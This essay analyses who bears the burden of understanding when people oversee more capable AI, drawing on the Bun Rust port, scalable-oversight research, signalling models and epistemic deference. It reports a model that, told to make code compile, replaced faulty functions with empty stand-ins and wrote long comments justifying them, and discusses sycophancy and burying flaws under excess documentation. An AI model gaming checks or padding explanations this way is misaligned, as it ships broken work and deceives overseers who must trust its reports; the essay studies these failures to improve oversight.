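# Who bears the burden of understanding in human oversight of more capable AI systems

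## The work of understanding and how it can be divided

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when the risks call for it. It adds that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that action is needed and has enough control to take it.

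The first half of that condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. The overseer, meaning the person who must accept, reject or correct what a system produces, may be unable to produce the output herself. That alone does little harm, since plenty of people can judge a meal they could not cook. Oversight becomes a problem when she also cannot follow the output or cannot recognise its errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It also describes a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. The burden of understanding is the work of finding out whether such outputs are right, and why, together with the duty to do that work. People and machines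 can divide it in several ways.

### The Bun port

The rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, shows one division in detail. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who wrote the first version of Bun, describes how he moved it in May 2026 from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled the old version. A pre-release Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, did much of the rewriting. Sumner has an interest in the result because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

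The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. About 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once, ported it in 11 days under one supervising engineer. A person working eight hours a day would have had to read about 48,700 lines a day, or about a hundred lines a minute, to read the original once in that time. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

Machines did most of the checking. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two more reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. The Rust compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the workflows had to fix. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which works whatever language Bun is written in and makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms. Sumner read the translation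 guide, watched the workflows, confirmed that the tests were running, tried the program by hand and read "a lot of the code" next to the original, though he does not claim to have read all of it. He merged the change when every test passed on all six platforms.

Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) got through, and Sumner reports a fix for each. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion contained a line that the program needed to run. Zig runs such a line in every build, while Rust drops it from the build that users get. Such faults are hard to catch by reading the two versions side by side. Merging the port did not yet release it to the public, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own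 copy.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has a stake in the matter, thinks the checking fell short. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) calls the million lines unreviewed and asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should catch them in the new. The first objection holds only if review means review by a person. The second is harder to answer. The old tests measure whether the port behaves just like the original, which is what Sumner wanted, and the compiler now rules out many of the memory faults those tests missed. But about 4% of the new code sits in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler's guarantees are weaker, and the nineteen regressions got past the tests, the compiler and the reviewers. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so two reviews by the same model count for less than two independent ones.

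### Five tasks

The burden of understanding splits into five tasks, and in the Bun port different parties carried them.

| Task | What it involves | Who did it in the Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Stating reasons | Setting out why the output should count as right, or wrong | Sumner and the model, in a written guide for translating Zig patterns; the reviewing copies, in their objections |
| Choosing what to examine | Finding the places where a fault is likely or would matter | Sumner, who designed the checks and picked what to read himself; compiler errors and failed tests pointed to the rest |
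| Testing | Comparing the output with something independent of it | Reviewing copies, compiler and test suite; Sumner in part |
| Deciding | Accepting the output, rejecting it or sending it back | The workflows for single changes; Sumner for the whole |
| Answering for the decision | Explaining it to the people it affects and repairing what fails | Sumner and the Bun team |

The first row omits an episode in which the model, told to get the code to compile, began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of defence. The model's stated reasons had become evidence against its code, which matters for any method of oversight that depends on a system's explanations.

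Choosing what to examine determines what the person sees. In the contract example, Shah and colleagues propose a second AI system trained to find flaws. It would point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. Because the second system would do nearly all of the searching, the person would miss any clause it missed.

People also divide these tasks among themselves. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. This arrangement may work better than a single overseer, but it can also leave someone with the last two tasks and no means of doing the first three. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that make people responsible for preventing harm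 without giving them the power to prevent it.

### Three kinds of knowledge gap

Sumner could in principle have judged almost any line of the new code, but he was short of time. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, stress that overseers are often limited by time and attention as much as by competence. They also distinguish the specification gap, where a user cannot fully say what she wants, from the verification gap, where she cannot check what she gets. The Bun port had hardly any specification gap because the old program and its tests already defined what the new one should do. Few tasks come with a working original to copy, which limits how far the Bun result applies to other work.

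The knowledge gap, which is the system's advantage over its overseer, can take different forms. The system may have information that the overseer lacks, because it has read a document that she has not, or code that nobody has time to read. It can show her the relevant passages, though she then depends on its selection.

The gap may lie in reasoning ability. A spectator at a Go game can see every stone and still have no idea why a move is strong. More facts will not help her. She needs the argument broken into steps small enough to follow, and there may be far too many for her to work through.

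The gap may instead lie in concepts. Shah and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, and say it has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. They accept that a system may act on statistical patterns, or on concepts learned from experience, that have no short description in ordinary language. When the overseer asks such a system for its reasons, she gets either nothing she can use or a tidy substitute for the real ones. This is the hardest of the three gaps to close, because most proposals for oversight rely on the system stating its reasons.

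### Verdicts and understanding

An overseer can finish reviewing a system's output with more or less understanding of it. She may have only a verdict, accept or reject, perhaps because she trusted the system's view. She may have good grounds for her verdict, such as passed tests or a record of past success, but be unable to say why the output is right. Or she may understand why it is right, which also lets her predict how it would behave in cases that nobody has tested.

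The tests gave Sumner good grounds for trusting the new code. So that his team could also understand it, he decided at the outset to have the model imitate the old code closely instead of redesigning it. Anyone who knew the Zig version could then read the Rust one, but the team gave up, for the time being, whatever a freer rewrite might have gained.

Useful oversight can also start from partial judgments. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions so broad that no single specialist knows the answer, though a specialist can often say that a particular option is definitely wrong. Given enough of these exclusions, the paper's method can estimate a system's accuracy without anyone supplying the correct answers or understanding the whole question.

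Researchers in scalable oversight differ on how much the overseer should end up understanding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, which leaves open whether the weaker party must understand anything. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Samuel Bowman, then working on the problem at New York University and Anthropic, said that every answer people rely on should trace back to a situation in which a human fully understood why it was correct. He accepted that this would leave many questions open, because his approach yields no answer when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

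Google DeepMind words its target differently. Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for methods that aim to make human feedback on an output as good as it would be if the person understood all of the reasons why the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The actual overseer need not understand all the reasons, provided that her verdict matches that of someone who did. In principle, this target covers outputs that Bowman's standard would leave unresolved.

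This target is still very demanding. "All of the reasons" includes more than the system could report when asked. Shah and colleagues count everything the system contains, including habits learned in training that it can neither explain nor predict, much as a person may act on a bias she is unaware of. The target also assumes unlimited reflection, which nobody is capable of. Even a verdict that met the standard could allow harm. If a system designs a compound with a destructive property that it did not foresee, a person who knew all the system's reasons would not foresee that property either. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes and leave them to other safeguards.

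### Imitating the gap

No ideal overseer exists to compare a real one against, so researchers use a small-scale imitation called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model using the oversight technique under study, without help from experts or their writings. Experts take part only at the end, when they score the result. In a first trial, which used answer keys instead of live experts, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant about exam questions and about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to consult. They beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores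 by up to 36. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person had outscored the model without help, which left no gap to study.

Zhou and colleagues used the same design for people who order a website in plain language. Their system asks small multiple-choice questions before it builds anything, and users can answer "don't know". With GPT-5 writing the specification, the result met 67% of the points on a hidden list of what the user wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 62%, barely above the 60% from a coding tool that asked the user nothing. Language models also played most of the users and did most of the scoring, so this is weak evidence about people.

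Experiments that imitate the gap between a judge and a more capable AI are best at reproducing a gap in information. Shah and colleagues point out that hiding a text from the judge leaves her reasoning intact, whereas future systems may also out-reason or out-persuade her. Using a weak language model as the judge adds a gap in reasoning, but the model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. A gap in concepts is even harder to reproduce, because the experiment needs experts who can recognise the right answer.

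Proposals for sharing the burden follow three broad models. In the adversarial model, best known in the form of debate, one AI system looks for faults in another's answer and a person judges between them. In the Socratic model, one side questions the other until they find a weak point in a view or the person reaches the answer herself. In the cooperative model, the system explains or teaches, and the overseer assumes it does so in good faith. Bowman would not assume good faith from language models. He compared their position to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, rather than to peer review, where an author presumably believes what she submits.

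## Why each side would make the effort: models of communication

Economists have studied Bowman's problem of doubtful good faith since at least the early 1980s, usually with managers, lobbyists or sellers in mind. In their models, a sender knows something relevant to a decision that a receiver must make, and their interests only partly overlap. The models show when the sender has a reason to make himself understood, and how much the receiver can learn when the sender has no such reason.

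### Effort on both sides

Explaining and listening both take effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute can only judge the theorem by the author's credibility. A reader with time and training can check the proof itself, if the author wrote it clearly. How far a claim can be checked therefore depends partly on how much effort both sides make.

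In their model, the receiver chooses between a proposal and the status quo, which is worth nothing to either party. The proposal always benefits the sender, by an amount s. It may benefit the receiver, by an amount r, or harm her, and she initially believes that it is good for her with probability α. If she understood the sender's technical information, she would know whether the proposal is good for her, but the sender himself does not know. He puts effort x into explaining and she puts effort y into following, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each bears the burden of their own effort, which grows at an increasing rate as they try harder. She understands with probability x times y, so even a good explanation fails if she makes no effort to follow it.

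Suppose the receiver accepts only what she has understood and found good. The sender then expects to gain xyαs, less the cost of his effort, and the receiver expects to gain xyαr, less the cost of hers. Call αs the sender's stake, A, and αr the receiver's stake, B. Each side adds effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, which is Ay for the sender and Bx for the receiver. Since each side's marginal benefit rises with the other's effort, the two efforts reinforce each other.

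Some invented numbers illustrate this. If the costs are x³/3 and y³/3, the marginal costs are x² and y², and the conditions become x² = Ay and y² = Bx. Multiplying them gives x²y² = ABxy, so if both sides try at all, the chance of understanding is AB. With A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, the sender's effort is about 0.68, the receiver's is about 0.58, and the chance is 0.40. If the sender's stake were halved to 0.4 and the receiver went on listening as before, the chance would fall to 0.28. But she listens less when he explains less, which makes him explain even less, and the chance ends up at 0.20.

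Zero effort on both sides also satisfies the two conditions, because neither party gains anything by trying alone. Dewatripont and Tirole note that this equilibrium always exists, and they set it aside in favour of the one that is best for both parties. With the costs above it is fragile, since a slight effort by one side makes a larger effort worthwhile for the other. It becomes a real danger when even the first step is hard, as when a reader must learn a new notation before the first line makes sense. If every unit of effort costs each side an extra 0.09, the best attainable chance of understanding drops from 0.40 to 0.17. If the extra cost is 0.10, no pair of positive efforts is an equilibrium and communication stops. Dewatripont and Tirole show that communication can break down suddenly in this way when either party's stake falls or when anything makes communication harder, including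 poor teaching, a less able receiver or a lack of shared background.

The order of moves matters too. If the receiver can see how good the explanation is before she decides how closely to read it, the sender has an extra reason to write it well. In the numerical example, this alone raises the chance of understanding from 0.40 to 0.60. An overseer gets some of this benefit if she can skim an explanation and stop reading if it is muddled. Over several rounds, a receiver who fails to understand the first instalment may conclude that the sender has little interest in being understood, and stop listening.

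Dewatripont and Tirole support their account of the receiver with experiments on persuasion from social psychology. People think harder about an argument when the issue affects them, when they expect to explain it later, and when they alone are responsible for the judgment. They think less hard when they are one of several evaluators. In the model, sharing responsibility lowers the receiver's stake, which in turn lowers the sender's effort. This is a reason to be cautious about adding human reviewers unless each is individually responsible for something. However, the experiments tested people listening to other people, so they are not direct evidence of how someone reads a machine's output.

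### The default decision

A programmer must understand a piece of code to extend it, but a manager can approve its release without understanding it. Dewatripont and Tirole call the programmer's kind of decision executive and the manager's kind supervisory. Much human oversight of AI is supervisory, and in those cases the sender's incentive to communicate clearly depends on what the receiver does when she has not understood.

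If the receiver thinks the proposal is probably bad for her, she turns it down unless the sender convinces her otherwise, so he has to explain it. If she thinks it is probably good, she approves it without an explanation. The sender then gains nothing by explaining, because more information could only make her withdraw her approval. He does best by making no effort, whatever she does, so she makes none either because her attention would be wasted.

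With the costs used above, the receiver can do much worse when the sender's interests are slightly closer to her own. Suppose the proposal is worth 1.6 to the sender, and the receiver either gains 1 or loses 1 from it. If the chance that it is good for her is 49%, she rejects by default. Both sides make an effort, she understands with probability 0.38, and her expected gain after costs is 0.13. If the chance is 51%, she approves everything unread. Her expected gain falls to 0.02, 49% of what she approves harms her, and the sender's expected gain rises from 0.20 to 1.60.

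She could protect herself by refusing any proposal she doesn't understand, even if it is probably good. If the chance of a good proposal is 51%, this rule would raise her expected gain from 0.02 to 0.14. Above about 64%, the rule would leave her worse off because she would turn away too many good proposals. The rule is also hard to keep because when she doesn't understand a promising proposal, she would do better to approve it that time, and a sender who expects her to give in will not explain. The rule therefore works best when somebody else enforces it, for example through a procedure she cannot waive.

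A rule's content matters as much as its strictness. Sumner would merge the Bun port only when every test passed, which gave the workflows a reason to pass the tests but no reason to make the code understandable, so he had to ask for that separately.

The argument against approving by default is weaker when the sender knows whether the proposal is good for the receiver. He then explains only the good ones, since he can't convince her about the bad ones. A failure to explain becomes a warning sign, and she may reasonably reject a proposal she was initially inclined to accept. If he expects this, he has to explain. But Dewatripont and Tirole find that an equilibrium in which he explains nothing and she approves everything can also exist under the same conditions. When her initial trust is high enough, the equilibrium with explanation disappears. Whether approval by default ends explanation therefore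 depends on how much she trusts the sender and on how both sides expect her to interpret a failure to explain.

A good reputation can have the same effect as a favourable default. Dewatripont and Tirole use the word "cue" for information about the sender's credibility rather than about the proposal. A bad cue discourages the receiver from reading the argument. A moderately good cue encourages her to read it, because the argument is more likely to be worth the effort. If the cue is very good, she trusts the sender enough to approve without reading. For AI systems, benchmark scores and a record of past success would be cues.

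A sender can also conceal unfavourable facts by sending too much information. Dewatripont and Tirole mention managers who bury a board of directors in minor papers, and patent attorneys who cite piles of marginal patents so that a hurried examiner misses the close ones. Sending very little would look suspicious. Suppose that 60% of proposals are good for the receiver, and that one document is enough to judge a fifth of proposals while the rest take two. The receiver has time to read only one document, and senders with bad proposals always send two. When two arrive, she cannot tell whether the proposal is bad or merely complicated. For every 48 good proposals that come with two documents there are 40 bad ones, so she approves them all. With time to read both documents, she would have approved only the good ones. Sumner's order to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of defence guards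 against such padding, though it also means refusing an occasional sound but complicated fix.

### Talk that nobody can check

A receiver who cannot check a message has only the sender's word to rely on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much that word can convey when sending a message does not itself affect either party's payoff and the two parties want somewhat different things. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of teaching slides, works through the simplest case.

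Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It might represent how much reliance an output deserves. The sender knows the number. The receiver wants to rely on the output to exactly that degree, while the sender wants her to rely on it more by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each loses the square of the difference between her actual reliance and the level they want.

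The sender cannot credibly report the exact number. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. She would learn to discount his reports, he would inflate them further, and the exact figures would lose their meaning. He can still credibly tell her that the number lies in some range, such as "low" or "high", and she then acts on the midpoint of that range.

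The bias determines how wide the ranges must be. A sender whose number falls exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between naming either one, since otherwise senders near the border would misreport. He wants her to act at b above the border, so he is indifferent only if the midpoints of the two ranges are equally far from that point. This requires the upper range to be 4b longer than the lower one. The same holds at every border, so each range is 4b longer than the one before it. If the first has length a, then N ranges have a total length of Na + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since a must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

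With b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, and four give 1.2, which is above it. The sender can therefore use at most three distinct messages, whatever language he has. They cover 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. Two ranges require 4b to be less than 1, so once the bias reaches 0.25, a single range covers the whole scale and he conveys nothing. The table uses the formula Jiang derives for the remaining uncertainty, and gives the square root of the receiver's average squared error.

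| Sender's bias b | Most distinct messages | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

These are best cases, because every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course).

The ranges are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so a sender who wants her to rely on the output more than she should is most informative when he admits that it deserves little reliance. The result is similar when she does not know whether he is biased. Morgan and Stocken studied that case in 2003 with stock analysts in mind and, in Jiang's summary, found that analysts could communicate bad news credibly, but not good news. An overseer who is unsure of a system's aims would have the same reason to give more weight to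 its admissions than to its assurances.

Oversight often ends in a yes-or-no decision, and the outlook for communication is worse in that case. Wolitzky observes that if the sender wants a yes whatever the truth, nothing he says can inform the receiver in any equilibrium. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the sender also always wants a yes, but he can inform the receiver because she can understand his evidence and judge it herself. An explanation from an AI system that always favours acceptance of its own work is therefore useful only to the extent that the overseer can test it.

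A listener can sometimes learn more by changing the question. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one, but does not care which. He has no motive to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe him. If each good's value and the value to her of not buying are drawn at random, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both parties gain. An overseer might likewise learn more by asking a system which of two solutions is better than by asking whether one of them is good enough. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might let that preference decide what he says.

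### Rival informants

A receiver who learns too little from one interested party might turn to several. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that competition among such parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold facts but cannot lie successfully.

Under that assumption, a shrewd receiver may not need competition between senders. If she assumes the worst whenever a sender stays silent, any sender with something better to show has a reason to show it. This works only if she knows what the sender could have disclosed and which conclusion he favors. A person overseeing a system that knows far more than she does may not know either of these things.

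Competition between the parties is not always enough for a receiver who is less well informed or less shrewd. It can make up for what she lacks if their interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance their welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth turns out to be, some party must want it known. Debate is meant to meet this condition by giving two systems opposing answers to defend. Two copies of one model do not meet it if both benefit when a person accepts their joint work, however much they discuss that work. A party that wants the truth known but has not found it does not meet the condition either.

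Adding informants can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when concealing or falsifying information is costly, one sender's openness encourages the other's under some conditions. When disclosure is costly, each sender has less reason to disclose if the other is likely to, and the receiver can end up knowing less than she would have learned from one sender alone. Finding a flaw in a long proof and explaining it so that a layperson can check it looks more like a disclosure cost. An overseer who adds a second critic should therefore check that the first is not making less effort as a result.

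Competition can also help when nobody can verify anything. Wolitzky describes a receiver who asks two senders the same question and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both of them dislike. A sender who expects the other to tell the truth therefore does best by telling it too. Wolitzky calls the assumption that such an action exists "not necessarily" realistic. The scheme also punishes only disagreement, so two systems that make the same mistake would go unpunished.

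### Stakes set by training

A human adviser comes with his own interests, and the receiver can only guess at them or try to change his pay. The developer of an AI system has more influence, because training shapes whatever serves as the system's stake. In principle, the developer could raise A directly by rewarding the system when a reader judges its output correctly. Rewarding the reader's approval instead pushes the system towards the position of Dewatripont and Tirole's sender, who gains from acceptance whether or not the proposal is good. The system may also learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, which would leave the overseer with a sender whose bias she can neither look up nor negotiate.

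The two sides also differ in how much effort communication takes. A language model can produce long explanations quickly, so its effort may hardly limit understanding. In the cubic example, the chance of understanding rises from 0.40 to 0.71 if the sender can give the best possible explanation effortlessly, and the remaining shortfall comes from the receiver's limited effort. Easy explanation therefore shifts the burden to the overseer's attention, and it also makes it easy to flood her with documents.

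The senders in these models also work out how the receiver will respond and choose the best reply. An AI system may instead follow habits that suited the people who rated its answers during training. If those people spent a minute on each answer, the habits would suit a reader who has a minute, even when the current overseer has a week. A stricter default would then change little until it was also used in training.

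Economists have relaxed the assumption that the sender is purely strategic. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, review several such variants of Crawford and Sobel's model. In Chen's, a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe what they hear. Under a further technical condition, only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model as these honest senders and trusting receivers become rarer. In Olszewski's, the receiver has information of her own and the sender wants her to think him honest. If he wants this strongly enough, he reveals everything. Training a system to be honest might achieve something similar. But Chen and Olszewski assume that some senders are honest or want to seem honest, whereas an overseer would have to find out whether this is true of her system.

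In Dewatripont and Tirole's main model, the receiver may fail to take in the sender's information, but if she does take it in, she always learns correctly whether the proposal is good for her. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that she wrongly believes she has understood, which matters a great deal for oversight. In a footnote, they consider a small chance that she mistakes a bad proposal for a good one, and observe that a sender who knows his proposal is bad would then have a reason not to admit it. With a system skilled at persuasion, that chance may not be small, and the system's effort to explain could raise the risk of a wrong approval instead of lowering it.

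## Accepting the system's word: when deference is justified

A reader who wrongly thinks she has understood a persuasive explanation may do worse than one who never read it and trusted a reliable author. People often trust doctors, lawyers and auditors this way, adopting the expert's view because the expert holds it. Philosophers call this deference. An overseer who defers skips nearly all the work of evaluating the individual output, but she has to find out whether the source deserves her trust.

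### Authority and truth-tracking

An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source much better placed than a given person to reach the truth about some subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) compares several more precise definitions. Jäger prefers to require that the person correctly believe the source to be better placed in this way. Some philosophers require only the belief, which gives a charlatan authority over everyone he fools. In Jäger's fullest definition, the person correctly believes that the authority is able and prepared to help her reach some epistemic goal, and the authority has this ability because it is substantially better placed in the domain than she is.

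The advantage has to be substantial. Jäger points out that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority is also limited to a domain and a period, so a system might lose it after an update, and it depends on the goal. A system could be an authority on how a protein folds without being able to help anyone understand why, whereas Jäger's "Socratic" authority may lack the answer and still improve another person's understanding of the question. The words "and prepared" in the definition exclude a system that has the answer but reports something else.

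Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) helps define a good report from an AI system. Nozick held that a person's belief tracks the truth if she would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Similarly, a system's report that a contract is safe tracks the truth if the system would not give that report if the contract were unsafe and would give it if the contract were safe.

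A high score does not guarantee either condition. Suppose 95% of contracts are safe. A system that calls every contract safe is right 95% of the time, but it fails the first condition completely because it calls unsafe contracts safe too. The overseer needs separate error rates for safe and unsafe contracts to notice this.

Nozick added that when we imagine the claim being false, we must keep fixed the method by which the person came to believe it. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she is looking at him and would have seen if he were ill. A system might judge a contract by reading its clauses, or by recognising the type of contract and reporting what is usual for that type. The two methods give different answers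 only for unusual contracts, so an overseer who tests only ordinary ones cannot tell which method the system uses.

### The track-record argument

The case for complete deference comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz argued that an authority does people a service if following its directives helps them act on their own reasons better than working things out themselves would. To get that benefit, they must replace their own assessment with the directive. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. Her preemption thesis holds that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in McMyler, 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*). Its main support is the track-record argument, which holds that if the authority is right more often than I am, I can match its accuracy only by always following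 it.

Some invented numbers show how strong the argument is. A system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. The overseer is right 75% of the time, and her errors are independent of the system's. The table shows what happens on average over 400 questions.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 285 | 15 |
| Overseer wrong | 95 | 5 |

If she always defers, she gets 380 answers right, or 95%. If she overrides the system whenever they disagree, she is back to her own answers and gets 300 right, or 75%. If she tosses a coin to settle each disagreement, she gets 340 right on average, or 85%. That is 40 fewer than if she always defers, because the system is right in 95 of the 110 disagreements.

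The same table shows what she would lose by ignoring her own view. The system's answer is right 98.3% of the time when she agrees with it, but only 86.4% of the time when she disagrees. Those disagreements make up little more than a quarter of the questions but contain 15 of the system's 20 errors. Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the answer, though not to change it. If she can send these questions to an expert or run a decisive test, she will catch all 15 errors.

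Jäger reports a general version of this point from Katherine Dormandy, who argues that an authority's belief plus an independent reason supports a claim better than the belief alone. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has probably considered the reason already, so the layperson would be counting it twice. How much this matters depends on how the overseer's errors overlap with the system's. Suppose she makes all 20 of the system's mistakes and 80 more of her own, perhaps because both learned from the same misleading textbook. She then agrees with the system whenever it is wrong, so rechecking their disagreements catches none of its errors.

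Zagzebski's position is less extreme than the word "replaces" suggests. Zagzebski (2017) writes in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that preempted reasons do not disappear and that people should not ignore them. They remain reasons for beliefs outside the authority's scope. On that reading, an overseer could accept the system's answers and still use her own doubts to decide which ones to check again.

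### When to overrule the system

An overseer may notice something more specific than her own disagreement, such as a total that does not add up. Suppose such a warning sign accompanies 40% of the system's errors. If the system gets 20 of 400 questions wrong, the sign appears with 8 of those errors, and reversing them gives 8 more correct answers. But reversing a correct answer loses one, so acting on the sign helps only if it appears with fewer than 8 of the 380 correct answers, or about 2.1%.

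In general, the factor by which the sign is more common among wrong answers than among right ones must exceed the odds that the system is right, which here are 19 to 1. The overseer's disagreement alone has a factor of only 3, because it accompanies 75% of the system's errors and 25% of its correct answers. If three independent overseers of the same ability all contradicted the system, their combined factor would be 27, which is enough, and they would be right 59% of the time. Real reviewers often share training and sources, so their agreement would usually be weaker evidence.

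The requirement for overriding gets stricter as the system improves. At 99% accuracy, overriding on a sign that appears with 40% of errors helps only if the sign appears with fewer than 0.4% of correct answers. If it appears with 1% of correct answers, overriding would raise a 95% system to about 96% but lower a 99% system to 98.4%. An overseer who keeps overriding on the same grounds can therefore go from improving accuracy to reducing it, even if she is as skilled as before. If she checks further when she sees the sign instead of reversing the answer, false alarms take time but don't reduce accuracy.

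### Replacing reasons or adding to them

A layperson may have a good reason that an expert is unaware of. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed. He could not tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations, and an overseer whose system gives an answer without an explanation is in the same position.

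Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, allow an exception when the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. They say that the question is then no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that, by the same rule, the astronomer would lose authority over anyone who did see the comet. The objection is fair, but the dispute makes little difference to oversight, because both sides allow the layperson to trust what she sees. An overseer who can run a program and watch it crash need not defer to a system's assessment that the program is sound.

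Arnon Keren defends preemption by appealing to the nature of trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, which someone who keeps weighing her own reasons has not done. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can lower her guard only partly. For an overseer, Keren's argument may even count against preemption, since other people rely on her to stay somewhat on guard.

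In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) extends the debate to machines. He uses the name AI Preemptionism for the view that a user should let the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons. The view has some appeal because certain narrow systems outperform experts and never get tired. But Lange thinks AI makes the usual objections to preemption more serious. A strong record can persuade users that the system already takes account of everything they know. A system that also shapes what people read can entrench its own errors. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own grounds for a judgement without gaining new ones.

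Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice when an expert is failing. This claim fits an image classifier better than a current language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning. An overseer would still need to check whether the model expresses doubt more often when its answer is wrong.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the user treats the system's output as a weighty reason and combines it with her own reasons. She should withhold or revisit her deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she defers. He thinks this would keep experts in practice and provide an argument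 for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values.

In ordinary cases his rule gives the same answers as preemption, so its value depends on how well users recognise the four exceptions. The third is the easiest to defend with numbers. If two systems with independent errors are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they agree on about 90% of them, and their shared answer is right 99.7% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so deferring to either is no better than guessing. Two copies of one model would offer much less protection because they may share errors.

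The exception for independent reasons is the riskiest. People can nearly always think of something the system might have missed, and a user who overrides it each time will soon be less accurate than the system. Lange suggests that the user could instead give the system the new reason and ask for an updated assessment. That is sensible if the system weighs the reason on its merits. But language models tend towards sycophancy, adjusting their answers to please the user, so the answer might change only because the user objected.

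### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. On a common view, an authority knows or understands more than a novice, and knowledge requires beliefs, which a language model may not have. Rico Hauswald (2025) sees three ways to respond: deny that such systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority, which is the option he chooses. On his account, as quoted in Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), a user defers to a system by treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, strong enough for the user to adopt the view they suggest. The outputs deserve this treatment if they are reliably related to the truth.

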